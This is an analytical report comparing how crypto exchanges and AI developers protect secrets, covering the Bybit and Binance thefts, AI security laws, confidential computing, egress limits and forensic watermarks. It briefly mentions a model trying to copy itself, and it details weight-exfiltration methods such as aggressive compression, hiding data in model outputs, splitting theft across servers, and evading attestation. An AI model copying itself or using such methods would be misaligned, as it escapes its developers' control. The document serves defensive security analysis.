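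South Korea raised the share of digital assets that exchanges must keep in cold wallets from 70% to 80%, according to Blockmedia's *South Korea Increases Digital Asset Cold Wallet Storage Requirements to 80%*. The new minimum applies to an exchange's total holdings, not to each currency. An exchange with $8 billion in bitcoin and $2 billion in ether could comply by keeping all the bitcoin offline and all the ether online. A thief who reached its hot wallets could then take every customer's ether.

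The regulator held an emergency meeting on 2 November 2026, three days after the Binance theft (30 October, Korean time). 윤 (2026) reported in *금융위, 바이낸스 해킹 관련 가상자산 긴급회의* that officials examined how Korean exchanges controlled access to their systems, approved and signed withdrawals, and managed administrators' privileges. These were sensible things to examine, because they concerned the part of Binance that had failed. The regulator also asked exchanges to move more coins offline, hire more people to respond to incidents and add to their reserves.

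*해킹 의심 시 코인 입출금 막는다⋯금융위, 거래소 보안 강화* (윤, 2026) reports that more measures followed on 12 November. Korean law had allowed exchanges to block withdrawals because of hacking only when a hack was obvious. The regulator promised a letter confirming that it would not penalise an exchange for blocking withdrawals on suspicion of a hack. This could matter a great deal in a twenty-minute theft, when staff may have no time to ask a lawyer. Exchanges must also either monitor their systems around the clock or process deposits and withdrawals only while their security staff are working.

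The same announcement showed that firms had faced little outside checking. Only five of the country's 28 crypto firms had joined the Financial Security Institute, which shares threat information and helps find weaknesses. Firms had no duty to undergo security checks beyond those for a general certificate called ISMS. The regulator planned to write a standard specifically for exchanges by the end of the year, including better transaction verification and control over wallet access.

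South Korean financial authorities now advise exchanges with few deposits and withdrawals to consider keeping all customers' coins offline. *금융당국, 소규모 가상자산사업자에 콜드월렛 100% 전환 권고* (노, 2026) reported in December that small exchanges including Foblgate and Flybit had done so. The advice reached exchanges through an industry body's self-regulation and is less binding than the legal minimum. It would not have protected Bybit, whose wallet was already offline.

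### Rules elsewhere that require attacks by outsiders

Some regulators are stricter than New York's about who does the testing. Dubai's crypto regulator, for example, requires licensed firms to hire an independent third party for penetration tests at least once a year. Its rulebook also covers how firms manage keys and wallets.

In the European Union, crypto firms authorised under the Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA) must also comply with the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025. Supervisors can select important financial firms for "threat-led" penetration tests, normally every three years. The testers study the groups likely to attack the firm and imitate their methods on its live systems. A firm that uses its own testers must use external testers for at least every third test.

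This is the closest the law comes to requiring the elite outside team that RAND recommended for developers at SL3. Most crypto firms are probably too small for supervisors to select them, and a test every three years can miss a weakness that appears a month later. MiCA also makes a custodian liable to customers for coins lost in an incident that is its fault, up to their market value. This gives its owners a financial reason to prevent theft, as long as the firm has enough money to pay.

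### The rules that applied to Bybit and Binance

Neither exchange held a New York licence for the platform that thieves robbed. South Korea's minimum did not apply to those platforms either.

Bybit had its headquarters in Dubai but did not have a full licence there in February 2025. The emirate's regulator had given it provisional approval in September 2024, which did not yet allow it to serve customers there. Bybit had licences or registrations in some other countries, but these covered only its local businesses. The best-known outside check on its main platform was proof of reserves, which did not test how executives approved transfers.

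Binance was under more supervision. Since January 2026 its main platform had operated through three companies licensed by Abu Dhabi's financial regulator, one of them responsible for custody. The regulator's guidance for crypto firms covers technology and the storage of private keys. After Binance pleaded guilty to US charges in 2023, American authorities also appointed monitors, but the monitors' task was to check its compliance with money-laundering and sanctions laws.

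Binance had also advertised ISO 27001 certification for years. The theft showed that customers could not treat a licence or a certificate as evidence that the signing service would reject an intruder's request. Auditors may never have examined the machines that signed withdrawals, because a certificate for one of Binance's regional businesses need not have covered them.

### The European Union's duties for AI developers

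The EU's AI Act is the strongest law on protecting model weights. Since 2 August 2025, providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable models, have had to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. Providers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

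The Act doesn't define "adequate". A code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025 fills in much of the detail. Signing is voluntary, but developers that don't sign must show in another way that they comply with the Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

A developer that signs the code must state which attackers its security should stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders. An earlier draft was stricter and set RAND's SL3 as the minimum. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard excludes employees with access to systems that process weights, so either Anthropic's goal under the code is broader than ASL-3 or the company interprets "insider threats" narrowly.

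The code also lists measures for weights that the developer has not released:

- a register of every device and location that holds a copy;
- encryption of stored copies and of copies in transit;
- limits on which people and programs can reach the weights, with a review at least every six months;
- background checks on people who might get access;
- protection against a model that tries to copy itself.

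A custodian would recognize several of these. The register, for instance, has the same purpose as the log of a key ceremony, which is to keep track of every copy so that the firm can protect it.

The code also lists independent security reviews and realistic attack exercises as ways to check that the measures work. But a developer can replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, and it can introduce measures gradually as its models become more capable. The code therefore encourages outside tests of weight protection more than it strictly requires them. The Commission could go further, because the Act lets it evaluate a model and appoint independent experts when a developer's documents are not enough to establish compliance.

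Signatories must report a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights, to the EU's AI Office within five days of learning about it, but the public might not learn of the theft. New York gives crypto firms three days to report an incident, starting only when the firm has determined that one occurred.

### California's and New York's AI laws

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must publish and follow a safety framework that describes, among other things, its cybersecurity practices for keeping insiders and outsiders from altering or transferring unreleased weights.

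The law does not require a particular level of security. A developer with modest protections complies if it describes them truthfully and applies them. Developers may also leave out of the public version any details that would help an attacker, provided they keep a full copy and explain in general terms what they removed.

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Unauthorised access to weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. If someone stole a complete frontier model and sold it to a rival, the developer would therefore not have to report the theft under this provision until somebody was hurt. A crypto firm in New York has to report a serious break-in whether or not anyone is injured.

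Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million, and only the attorney general can bring a case. An earlier version of the bill would have required annual outside audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before passing it. The law as passed requires developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the measures against them, but it does not require developers to let those third parties attack the systems that hold the model weights.

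New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and legislators amended it in 2026 to match California's law more closely. Like California's law, it requires developers to publish a framework that covers the security of model weights. Developers have only 72 hours to report an incident. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

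The RAISE Act creates an office for AI inside the Department of Financial Services, the same department that examined bitFlyer. Its staff will have colleagues who know how to inspect a security programme and have seen how firms use templates. But the Act does not license AI developers, so the department has no licence to revoke, and it mainly requires developers to disclose their own choices. Whether the office does more than collect documents will depend partly on the rules it writes.

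### Certificates and outside reviews at AI developers

Anthropic and OpenAI both advertise SOC 2 Type 2 reports and ISO 27001 certificates, and Google has long had them for its cloud services. Business customers want these mainly because they send the companies confidential data. An audit of a customer-facing service can cover some of the same logins, networks and servers that protect the model weights. It need not include the research systems where engineers train the next model, or test whether someone could steal a terabyte of data.

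Other organisations review developers' safety frameworks. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, asks experts to grade the companies, and in July 2025 none received better than a C+. SaferAI, a French non-profit, also rates how well companies manage risks. Both rely mostly on published documents and answers from the companies, so they can identify a missing commitment but can't detect a technical weakness such as an open port.

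Government institutes in Britain and the United States have more access to some models before release. They mainly test what the models can do and how well their safeguards resist misuse, rather than trying to steal the weights.

No law or certificate described here clearly requires outsiders to test how well a developer protects its model weights. A developer may well have hired outside testers voluntarily, but unless it published their report, as Coinbase did for its signing library, the public would have to rely on the developer's own account of the results.

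### Whether audits prevent theft

The best argument for audits is that they find ordinary neglect. New York's examiners found a company whose policies still named a fictional firm, and Cure53 found missing checks in Coinbase's code, which Coinbase then added. Managers may also pay for work they have postponed because an audit is approaching.

A single theft from a certified firm, such as Binance, is weak evidence against audits. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an exchange has a 2% chance of a major theft each year and that good audits reduce it to 1%. Among 100 audited exchanges, thieves would still rob about one a year. Newspapers would report that the victim had a certificate, and nobody would notice the theft that audits had prevented. Comparing audited firms with unaudited ones is also difficult, because the largest exchanges buy the most audits and attract the most capable thieves.

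More seriously, the usual audits did not test the two systems that failed, Bybit's approval procedure and Binance's signing service. An auditor could test both in an afternoon by submitting a false transaction and seeing whether anything stopped it, but a firm can get a SOC 2 report or an ISO 27001 certificate without such a test.

The audits firms now buy therefore protect fairly well against carelessness but poorly against a state's hackers. They are still worthwhile for AI developers. If researchers at some of them kept weights on laptops in 2025, as Thiergart said, even an unambitious auditor with the right scope could have found a problem worth fixing. Against stronger attackers, DORA's threat-led tests are a better model than another certificate.

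The table compares the main duties. New York's crypto rules and DORA put more weight on checking, while the American AI laws put more on publication.

| Rule or certificate | Security duty | Who checks | What the public sees | Penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New York Parts 200 and 500 | A security programme based on the firm's own risks, with yearly tests | State examiners; testers may be employees | Settlements, but not the annual certificates | Fines decided case by case; possible loss of licence |
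| South Korea's user protection law | At least 80% of coins by value in cold storage | The financial regulator | Little, apart from figures that officials release | Sanctions by the regulator |
| MiCA and DORA | Safe custody, and tests by simulated attackers at selected firms | National supervisors and, in some tests, outside attackers | Usually not the test results | Sanctions set largely by member states; liability for lost coins |
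| SOC 2 and ISO 27001 | Controls within a scope the firm chooses | An auditor the firm pays | Often only that a report or certificate exists | Loss of the certificate or an unfavourable report |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Adequate protection of the most capable models | The European Commission, which can appoint experts | Summaries in some cases | Up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
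| California's SB 53 | To publish and follow a framework that covers weight security | The attorney general, with no routine security test | The framework, with sensitive details removed | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Much the same as California's | A new office in the financial regulator | The framework, with sensitive details removed | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

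## Which custody controls can protect weights

Some custody controls wouldn't work for weights, and others would work less well, because a developer has to keep the weights in memory for as long as the model serves customers. A custodian needs a private key for only a fraction of a second per transfer and can lock it away in between. This difference also gives developers one defence that custodians can't use.

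### Offline storage

Developers can keep some weights in cold storage. Most checkpoints, the copies they save during training, go unused afterwards. A drive in a vault protects an old checkpoint or a retired model about as well as it protects a private key. The developer can also encrypt the file and guard only the encryption key, which is usually 32 bytes, so custodians' methods for backing up keys apply directly.

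None of this protects a model that is answering customers. The cold-storage percentages that exchanges publish would be misleading for weights. An exchange with 98% of its coins offline loses at most 2% to a thief who empties its hot wallets, whereas a developer with 98 of 100 copies offline loses the whole model to a thief who copies one of the other two. Offline storage still helps by reducing the number of copies that need constant protection.

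A network with no outside connections is the closest equivalent to cold storage for a model in use. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* places the weights in "weight enclaves", isolated systems within a larger network that is cut off from the internet. Researchers elsewhere in the network test and sign their code before sending it to an enclave, and results come back over a restricted link. This design suits a developer that uses its best model mainly for its own research, which is the case the standard is chiefly written for, but it does not accommodate a public service.

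### Confidential computing, the nearest thing to an HSM

A hardware security module uses a key without releasing it, and an AI developer would like a machine that does the same with weights. But running a model normally requires multiplying by the unencrypted weights. Homomorphic encryption allows arithmetic on encrypted numbers, and the Paillier scheme used in two-party signing is a limited form of it. However, *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Pattern Labs (now Irregular) and Anthropic, describes homomorphic encryption as not yet usable at the scale and speed that AI models need. The weights therefore have to be unencrypted somewhere while the model runs.

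Confidential computing tries to keep weights unreadable while they are in use, even to the people who run the computer. The main processor encrypts what it keeps in memory, but the graphics processors (GPUs) that do most of the computation may not. *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) reports that NVIDIA's GPUs do not encrypt their own memory and that a firewall keeps other hardware from reading it.

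Before releasing the weights, the developer needs proof that the machine is genuine and is running the right software. Producing and checking this proof is called attestation. NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary* outlines the process for a model owner, and Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed how an H100 GPU proves its identity. Together, the steps are roughly these:

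1. The developer encrypts the weights and gives the encryption key to a key-release service, along with a policy that lists the software and hardware allowed to have it.
2. The operator of the data centre starts a confidential virtual machine, an isolated computer within a computer. As it starts, the processor records hashes of the software it loads. These hashes are called measurements.
3. The processor signs a report containing the measurements. The GPU signs its own report with a key derived from a secret that NVIDIA fused into the chip during manufacture.
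4. A verifier follows a chain of certificates from the GPU's signature back to NVIDIA, checks that NVIDIA has not revoked any of them, and compares the GPU's measurements with the values NVIDIA has published for approved software.
5. The key-release service compares all this evidence with the developer's policy. If everything matches, it sends the key to the virtual machine.
6. The virtual machine decrypts the weights, then encrypts them again for the trip to the GPU, which decrypts them into its protected memory.

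An administrator of the host computer can still switch off a confidential virtual machine, but should see only encrypted data. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* describes a commercial service that already runs models in such machines. It uses Intel's attestation service as the verifier, mainly so that customers can check a machine before sending it their data.

Custodians try to create keys inside the device that will hold them, and developers could eventually do the same with weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that for models needing SL4 or above, a developer may want to isolate the weights from the start of pretraining, so that even its own staff never have direct access. That would require confidential computing for training as well as for serving customers.

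### The cost in speed

Attestation is typically a one-time step at startup, according to NVIDIA, so it doesn't delay individual answers. The lasting slowdown comes from encrypting traffic between the processor and the GPUs, and between GPUs. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) measured this slowdown on NVIDIA's B200 chips, while Yin and Wang tested the newer B300.

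| Task | Chip | Speed lost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Multiplying large tables of numbers | B300 | 0.2% |
| Answering requests, well-configured software | B200 | 1–3% |
| Answering requests, before Yin and Wang's fixes | B300 | 13–27% |
| Answering requests, standard software | B200 | 30–40% |
| Training on eight GPUs | B200 | 10–13% |

The range is wide because each command to a B200 takes about 12 microseconds longer in confidential mode, and ordinary software sends many small commands. In a test by Asad and Grunseid, a simplified model sent about 181 commands for each step of text generation, and each step took 6.4 milliseconds in confidential mode instead of 2.6. When they bundled the commands into one, the difference almost disappeared. Yin and Wang found that changing one setting recovered 57% of the loss in one kind of workload, which would turn a 20% loss into about 9%.

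A developer that loses 3% of its speed needs about 3% more chips, while one that loses 30% needs 43% more. Cost is therefore a poor reason to reject confidential computing for customer-facing models if engineers have time to tune the software. The evidence is limited because both pairs of researchers work for companies in the confidential-computing business, and many of Yin and Wang's figures come from single runs. Neither team tested more than eight GPUs together, while training a frontier model takes many thousands.

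### Known weaknesses

The most serious weakness of hardware enclaves is physical access. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) showed in *TEE.fail* that some of the most widely used enclaves are not tamper-proof against physical access, although a RAND guide, *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, reports a crypto custodian's view that enclaves are. With second-hand equipment costing under $1,000, they built a device that sits between a server's memory and its processor and records the encrypted traffic. Intel's memory encryption always turns the same data at the same address into the same encrypted text, so they could recognise repeated values while the processor was signing a report. From these values they worked out the processor's secret attestation key.

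With that key, they could sign false reports for any machine. They also passed NVIDIA's attestation by presenting the report of a GPU in another computer. A key-release service that accepted such reports would send the key for the weights to an unprotected computer. The attacker might not have to enter the developer's data centre. If the policy accepts any genuine Intel processor, the attacker can buy one and take it apart at home, but would still need the encrypted weights and a way to contact the service.

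Intel told the researchers that it could not fix existing processors with an update, and neither Intel nor AMD promises to stop physical attacks. A developer can reduce the risk by releasing keys only to particular processors in buildings it trusts, but insiders at those buildings could still carry out such attacks. RAND's SL4 requires protection against physical attacks, so current products don't meet its conditions.

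The software has weaknesses too. Gu and colleagues found that an H100 encrypted the content of commands but left some surrounding information readable, and that a hostile host might repeat, reorder or drop commands. They did not extract any weights, but they could not assess the path that ordinary AI programs use most because NVIDIA's software for it is closed source. On the B300, Yin and Wang found that a customer could not use attestation to check the switches that connect the GPUs.

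NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists flawed model-serving code and a dishonest or compromised key-release administrator among the threats that the design does not stop. The comparison with an HSM is weakest here, because a device that only signs needs very little code, while a confidential virtual machine contains an operating system, drivers and a large program for running the model. An attacker who exploits a flaw in any of them may be able to read the weights from inside. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* adds that an attacker might copy the weights out by combining several approved operations in sequence, even if each is harmless alone.

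### Two-person approval

Requiring two people to approve an action also works well for protecting model weights, as long as the action is rare. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* calls for two people to authorise sensitive operations on a developer's most important models and on the keys that protect them. At least one must come from the most thoroughly vetted group of staff. The standard suggests enforcing this technically, for example by giving each person part of a key, so that staff in a hurry can't skip the rule.

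Approving access to weights can be harder than approving a payment. A payment has a recipient and an amount, and a careful signer can check both. A researcher running a new experiment next to the weights may submit thousands of lines of code, and the second approver could easily miss a few that copy data somewhere else. If researchers need approval twenty times a day, their colleagues will stop reading the requests. Bybit's signers approved a false transaction even though they used their approval procedure far less often.

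Developers should therefore reserve two-person approval for actions that are unusual and easy to describe, such as exporting a full copy, raising an egress limit or adding a program to the key-release policy. Changes to that policy need the most care, because anyone who can approve their own program can have the key sent to that program. Binance's attackers used a similar power when they deployed their own container among the wallet systems. One person should be able to shut down a suspicious transfer alone.

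### Splitting the key or the weights

Shamir's method can split the encryption key for a set of weights the same way it splits a private key. A developer could give shares to five executives and require three of them to open a backup. The protection ends when the model starts, because the machine that runs it needs the whole key and then holds the decrypted weights.

Multiparty computation could in theory let several machines run a model jointly while each holds only a share of every weight, so that no machine ever has the complete weights. Signing a transaction takes a handful of operations, but a large model performs trillions for each answer, many of which are hard to do on shares. Nobody has made this practical for a frontier model.

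Developers already divide weights in a simpler way, across several chips, because a large model doesn't fit on one. A thief who copies one chip's memory gets only part of the model, worth far less than the whole. But the chips are usually in the same rack, run the same software and have the same administrators, so one breach could expose every part, as it could with three signers who use the same web page. Dividing the weights between two sites with separate staff would be closer to a custodian's arrangement, but it would be slow because the sites would have to exchange intermediate results for every piece of text.

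*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) tested a defense similar to refreshing key shares. Each attention layer in a model uses the product of two matrices, *A* and *B*. The defender can regularly multiply one by a changing matrix and the other by that matrix's inverse. The product stays the same, so the model gives the same answers, but a piece of *A* stolen on Monday doesn't fit a piece of *B* stolen on Friday.

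In two-party signing, refreshing works because no machine ever has access to both shares. A thief on a model server can often copy *A* and *B* from the same moment, calculate their product and use it to convert pieces from different days to a common form. Brown and colleagues did this for a layer of a small model and got it working inside another model after only tens of training steps. Rebuilding a whole model this way was much harder, so the defence may still slow a thief down, but its protection is much weaker than the guarantee custodians get.

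### One signature and one query

The two industries differ most in what an attacker gains by misusing the system without stealing the key or the weights. A single signature can transfer everything in a wallet. One authorisation let Binance's attackers take $2.53 billion from a wallet whose key apparently never leaked. An unauthorised query to a model returns one answer, perhaps two kilobytes of text, and leaves the weights in place. Even if such answers consisted entirely of stolen weights, a thief would need a billion of them to copy a two-terabyte model.

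Keeping the secret inside the machine achieves much more for a developer than for a custodian. An attacker who can get a hardware security module to sign any request can steal the coins without extracting the key. One bad signature may be enough, so a custodian has to check every request. If a confidential server answers every request but never leaks the weights, an attacker gets only some answers. Those answers can be harmful, but the developer can cut off the misuse and still be the only one with the model. The developer can therefore put more of its effort into controlling which code can access the weights and how much data leaves the server.

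Model extraction means using a model's answers to work out its weights or imitate its abilities. This is easy for a very simple model. Suppose a model takes two inputs, computes a score *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *b* and converts the score into a probability *p*. An attacker can recover the score by calculating log(*p*/(1 − *p*)). Three queries are then enough to find all three weights: the inputs (0, 0) give *b*, (1, 0) gives *w*₁ + *b*, and (0, 1) gives *w*₂ + *b*.

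Brown and colleagues cite a 2016 attack of this kind on simple classifiers and a 2024 attack that recovered the final layer of a language model. The final layer is an easier target because it turns the model's internal numbers into scores for each possible next token in one linear step. Many non-linear steps separate the earlier layers from those scores, and no one has publicly shown a way to recover a whole frontier model from its answers. A service that returns only text, without the scores, gives an attacker less information.

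A rival can also copy a model without stealing its weights, by training its own model on a large number of the original's answers. Brown and colleagues report that such copies typically perform significantly worse than the original, but the loss is still real. Neither confidential computing nor an egress limit can prevent it, because the service is supposed to send those answers. The more relevant controls are limits on each customer's use and checks for groups of accounts that work together, which resemble an exchange's withdrawal limits.

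### Egress limits

*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains how egress limits can restrict how much an attacker steals, even if the defender doesn't recognise the attack. If only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes over its connections, whatever method they used.

A model with a trillion weights fills two terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. Copying it takes 16,000 seconds (about 4.4 hours) at 1 gigabit per second, or about 18.5 days at 10 megabits per second. The table also includes RAND's example rate for SL4, 5% of the weights' size per year, which is 100 gigabytes here. It also shows the effect of a thief compressing the weights first.

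| What leaves | 1 gigabit per second | 10 megabits per second | 100 gigabytes per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weights at 16 bits each | 4.4 hours | 18.5 days | 20 years |
| Weights at 4 bits each | 67 minutes | 4.6 days | 5 years |
| Weights at 1.15 bits each | 19 minutes | 32 hours | 17 months |
| Weights at 0.1 bits each | 100 seconds | 2.8 hours | 46 days |
| A 32-byte private key | Under a microsecond | 26 microseconds | 10 milliseconds |

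Custodians can't protect private keys by limiting outbound bandwidth. Even at one bit per second, a key would leak in just over four minutes. An ordinary Bitcoin or Ethereum signature is about 64 bytes, twice the size of the key, so any connection that can carry one signature can carry the whole key.

The third and fourth rows come from Brown and colleagues, who designed a compression method for stealing weights. Unlike ordinary compression, it doesn't have to leave a model that runs quickly, and a thief can repair the damaged copy later with more training. They reduced a model with 1.5 billion weights from 16 bits per weight to 1.15, and after repair it scored 54.9% on a general-knowledge test, against 56.5% for the original. A model with 7 billion weights did worse, falling from 70.5% to 48.5% at about 1.5 bits, though it had far less repair training. The 0.1-bit figure comes from a 70-billion-weight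 model that they compressed but did not run. They inferred that it might still work because the error in the compressed weights was small, so the fourth row is a pessimistic guess. RAND's advice to set limits as if the weights were at least ten times smaller now looks like a minimum.

A limit on each connection also gives much less protection when there are many connections. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) considers a thief who controls 10,000 servers and takes a different ten-thousandth of the weights from each. For the two-terabyte model, each server would send 200 megabytes, which takes under three minutes at 10 megabits per second. Because a thief can combine the pieces, the cap has to apply to the total data leaving all of a developer's sites.

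A cap on total outgoing data must leave room for the answers customers need, and a thief can hide stolen data in those answers. Brown and colleagues considered a case in which 200,000 fake accounts each receive ten pages of text a day, and a tenth of that data secretly carries weights, or 4.8 billion bits a day. Stealing a model with 1.8 trillion weights would take 6,000 days, or 188 days if the thief compressed it 32 times. If the developer had a 0.1% chance of noticing each day, compression would raise the thief's chance of finishing from about 0.25% to 83%. The estimate assumes that running so many fake accounts doesn't make detection more likely, which favors the thief. But if each account also received one picture a day, the compressed theft would take less than four days, so there is a good case for generating images on separate servers that don't hold the language model's weights.

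Developers can make data hidden in a model's answers easier to find. Rinberg and colleagues propose recording the random numbers that a model uses to choose its words, then having a separate, trusted server repeat some of the work. The server's results should match an unaltered answer almost exactly, but hiding data in an answer requires words the model would not have chosen. In their example, leaking a one-terabyte model through a terabyte of daily traffic would take more than 200 days instead of about one. They tested the method on models with up to 30 billion weights. Anthropic's prototype for checking which weights produced an answer may slow theft in the same way.

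The cap on outgoing data can be lower if a model's outputs are smaller. Text compresses much better than weights do, so *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* suggests compressing answers before they leave and lowering the cap to match. The most capable model could also send only a few bits at a time to a weaker model, which would write the full answer. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* recommends removing a model's intermediate reasoning before its results leave the enclave. It also acknowledges that a cap works only while the weights are much larger than the outputs people need.

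A network limit doesn't stop an insider from carrying weights out on a drive. A pocket-sized drive that writes a gigabyte per second can copy two terabytes in 33 minutes. Brown and colleagues explicitly exclude such insiders from their calculations. Stopping them requires blocked ports, searches at the door and, above all, weights that staff can't read, which is the purpose of confidential computing. Tight network limits can also create an opportunity for theft, because large legitimate transfers then have to travel on physical media. The SL5 standard requires encryption for these transfers, and a developer should also send the key separately.

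### Detection and recovery

After a theft, an exchange and an AI developer are in very different positions.

| | Stolen coins | Copied weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How the owner finds out | The balance falls, and anyone can see the transfer | Perhaps from the developer's own logs, or when a copy turns up |
| What the thief still has to do | Hide the trail and convert the coins to cash | Find suitable chips and run the model |
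| What others can do | Issuers can freeze some tokens | Nobody can disable a copy |
| What the owner can do | Move any remaining coins to new keys and buy replacements | Improve security for the next model |
| The owner's business the next day | Missing assets that it must replace | Outwardly unchanged |

The last row helps explain why a weight theft could go unnoticed. The developer still has the original weights and they still work, so no customer complains. The developer has lost only its position as the sole holder, and that loss doesn't appear in any account.

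Forensic watermarks are the nearest substitute for a public ledger. Brown and colleagues made tiny changes to randomly chosen weights in one layer of a model to encode a 128-bit message, which could record the data centre and the time. Adding the message took a tenth of a second, and they could still read it in full after further training on 1.2 million tokens. If every server's copy had its own mark, a developer that found a stolen model could tell where it came from.

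The developer can check stolen weights for a watermark only if it can get hold of them. It can do so if the thief publishes them, but not if a government uses them in a closed laboratory. Brown and colleagues didn't test whether a thief could remove the mark deliberately. A watermark is therefore useful for tracing a known leak, but much less useful for discovering that one has happened.

If the developer retrained or retired the model, the stolen copy would still work as well as before. The thief can also train away the copy's safeguards, as Thiergart pointed out in her 2025 talk, and the developer cannot control who uses it or for what. An exchange can repay its customers after a theft, as Binance promised to, but a developer cannot regain control of a stolen model by paying anyone.

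Stolen weights lose value only with time. A model that takes two years to leak may be out of date when the last piece arrives, so Rinberg and colleagues treat very slow leaks as less important than ones lasting days or weeks. Binance's staff had about twenty minutes to respond, while an egress limit can give a developer's staff weeks or months. They can use that time only if someone is looking at the logs, because the developer cannot freeze the weights after the last piece has left.

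## Were the robbed exchanges better or worse protected than AI developers?

Bybit and Binance probably made their keys harder to copy than AI developers make their weights. They don't seem to have had a similar advantage in protecting engineers' computers. Unlike AI developers, they had almost no way to slow a theft once it began. Outsiders know too little to rank the two groups, but they can consider how each attack would unfold at an AI developer and where a published control would have stopped it.

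### The same attacks at an AI developer

This test mostly uses Anthropic's controls because Anthropic has published the most. For other developers, outsiders would be unable to judge most stages.

Bybit's attackers first compromised a supplier, Safe. Safe's website sent code to the signers' browsers each time they opened it, so Bybit could not inspect the code first. An AI developer can often download a supplier's code, check it and keep using the checked version. Anthropic also scans outside code for known flaws, but such a scan would probably miss a change written for a single victim, like the one to Safe's script. Cathedral, the startup whose AI agents entered Anthropic's business systems in October 2026, also got in through suppliers' software. The published controls might stop an attack through a supplier, depending on the supplier.

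In both thefts, an engineer ran a stranger's code. A strict allow-list would probably have blocked the altered copy of Homebrew that infected Binance's Engineer A. A fake coding assignment is harder to block because engineers open it with programs they need for their work, and an allow-list that approves those programs may let them run whatever the assignment contains. The Hacker News reports that the download at Safe was a project for Docker, a common tool for running packaged software. According to Muncaster, Binance called the code in its engineer's assignment "zero-day malware". Anthropic claimed only that its allow-lists and monitoring block less sophisticated malware, so those controls might stop this stage of an attack.

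Attackers can also keep trying. If a developer faced 58 independent attempts in a year, about as many as Binance did, and had a 99% chance of stopping each one, it would still have a 44% chance (1 − 0.99⁵⁸) of missing at least one. The controls that an attacker meets after getting in therefore matter more.

At Safe, the attackers got past the second login factor with stolen session tokens. A physical security key would not prevent this either, unless the tokens worked only on the engineer's own computer. The attackers connected through a commercial VPN, and their connection data listed the operating system as Kali Linux, which is made for security testers. The engineer used a Mac, so software that checked for a change of operating system could have raised an alarm. Anthropic's two-party control is a better defence and would probably stop this stage of the attack, unless the intruder waited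 for the engineer to get a genuine approval and then used the same session.

Binance's attackers moved from one engineer's computer to two others through an internal AI tool. AI developers have disclosed little about what their internal tools can access, and they probably use more such tools than an exchange does. Anthropic restricted employees' use of one model in 2026 while it improved monitoring, so it evidently saw some risk. Outsiders can't judge whether an intruder could move between computers there in the same way.

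Anthropic's rules might stop the next stage of the Binance attack, which relied on a stolen token for deploying containers. Anthropic requires engineers to sign changes to important code, and some changes need extra reviewers, so one stolen token should not be enough. But Binance's attackers controlled the computers of two wallet engineers. If an AI developer accepts approval from any two colleagues, an intruder in that position could make a request on one computer and approve it on the other. Requiring the approver to touch a physical key for each request would make this much harder. Anthropic still had exceptions to its controls in May 2025.

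An intruder who can send requests to an AI model gets only answers, whereas an intruder at an exchange could get signatures that move billions of dollars. Monitoring might stop the requests, although Anthropic's monitoring failed to detect the contractors' misuse of its models for weeks. An intruder who can run code on the same server as the model is more dangerous, because without confidential computing that code may be able to read the weights from memory.

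The two industries differ most at the last stage, removal. Constantin reports that thieves drained 233 million XRP from five Binance wallets within four minutes and took most of what they stole in about twenty. To copy a two-terabyte model in twenty minutes, a thief would need a connection of more than 13 gigabits per second, which a working egress limit would probably prevent. But Binance's attackers had access to the wallet engineers' computers for nine days before they took anything, and a thief who spread the copying over nine days would need only about 21 megabits per second. Anthropic hasn't said whether its egress limit is lower than that.

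| Stage | At the exchange | Published control at an AI developer | Would it stop the attack? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supplier compromise | Bybit: altered script on Safe's website | Scans of outside code; equivalent controls at hosting partners | Might |
| Engineer's device | Both: an engineer ran a stranger's code | Allow-lists and monitoring | Might |
| Stolen session | Bybit: session tokens from Safe's engineer | Two-party control | Probably |
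| Internal AI tool | Binance: route to two more engineers | Little published | Cannot be judged |
| Deployment credential | Binance: one token for starting containers | Signed code changes, with extra reviewers for some | Might |
| Use of the protected asset | Bybit: a false transaction approved; Binance: unauthorised signing requests | Monitoring, and access that the developer can cancel | Might, and each answer gives away little |
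| Removal | Both: coins gone within minutes | An egress limit of unknown size | Probably, if the theft is fast; cannot be judged if it is slow |

A thief has to get past every stage, so several uncertain controls can add up to good protection. If four controls each had an independent 50% chance of stopping a thief, the thief would get past all four in only one of sixteen attempts on average. Real attempts are not independent, though. Binance's attackers failed in June, and what they learned helped them in October.

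### Provisional security levels for Bybit and Binance

RAND wrote its security levels for AI developers and calls judging which real systems meet them "challenging and even controversial". Any rating of an exchange against them is therefore rough, and it depends on how capable the attackers were.

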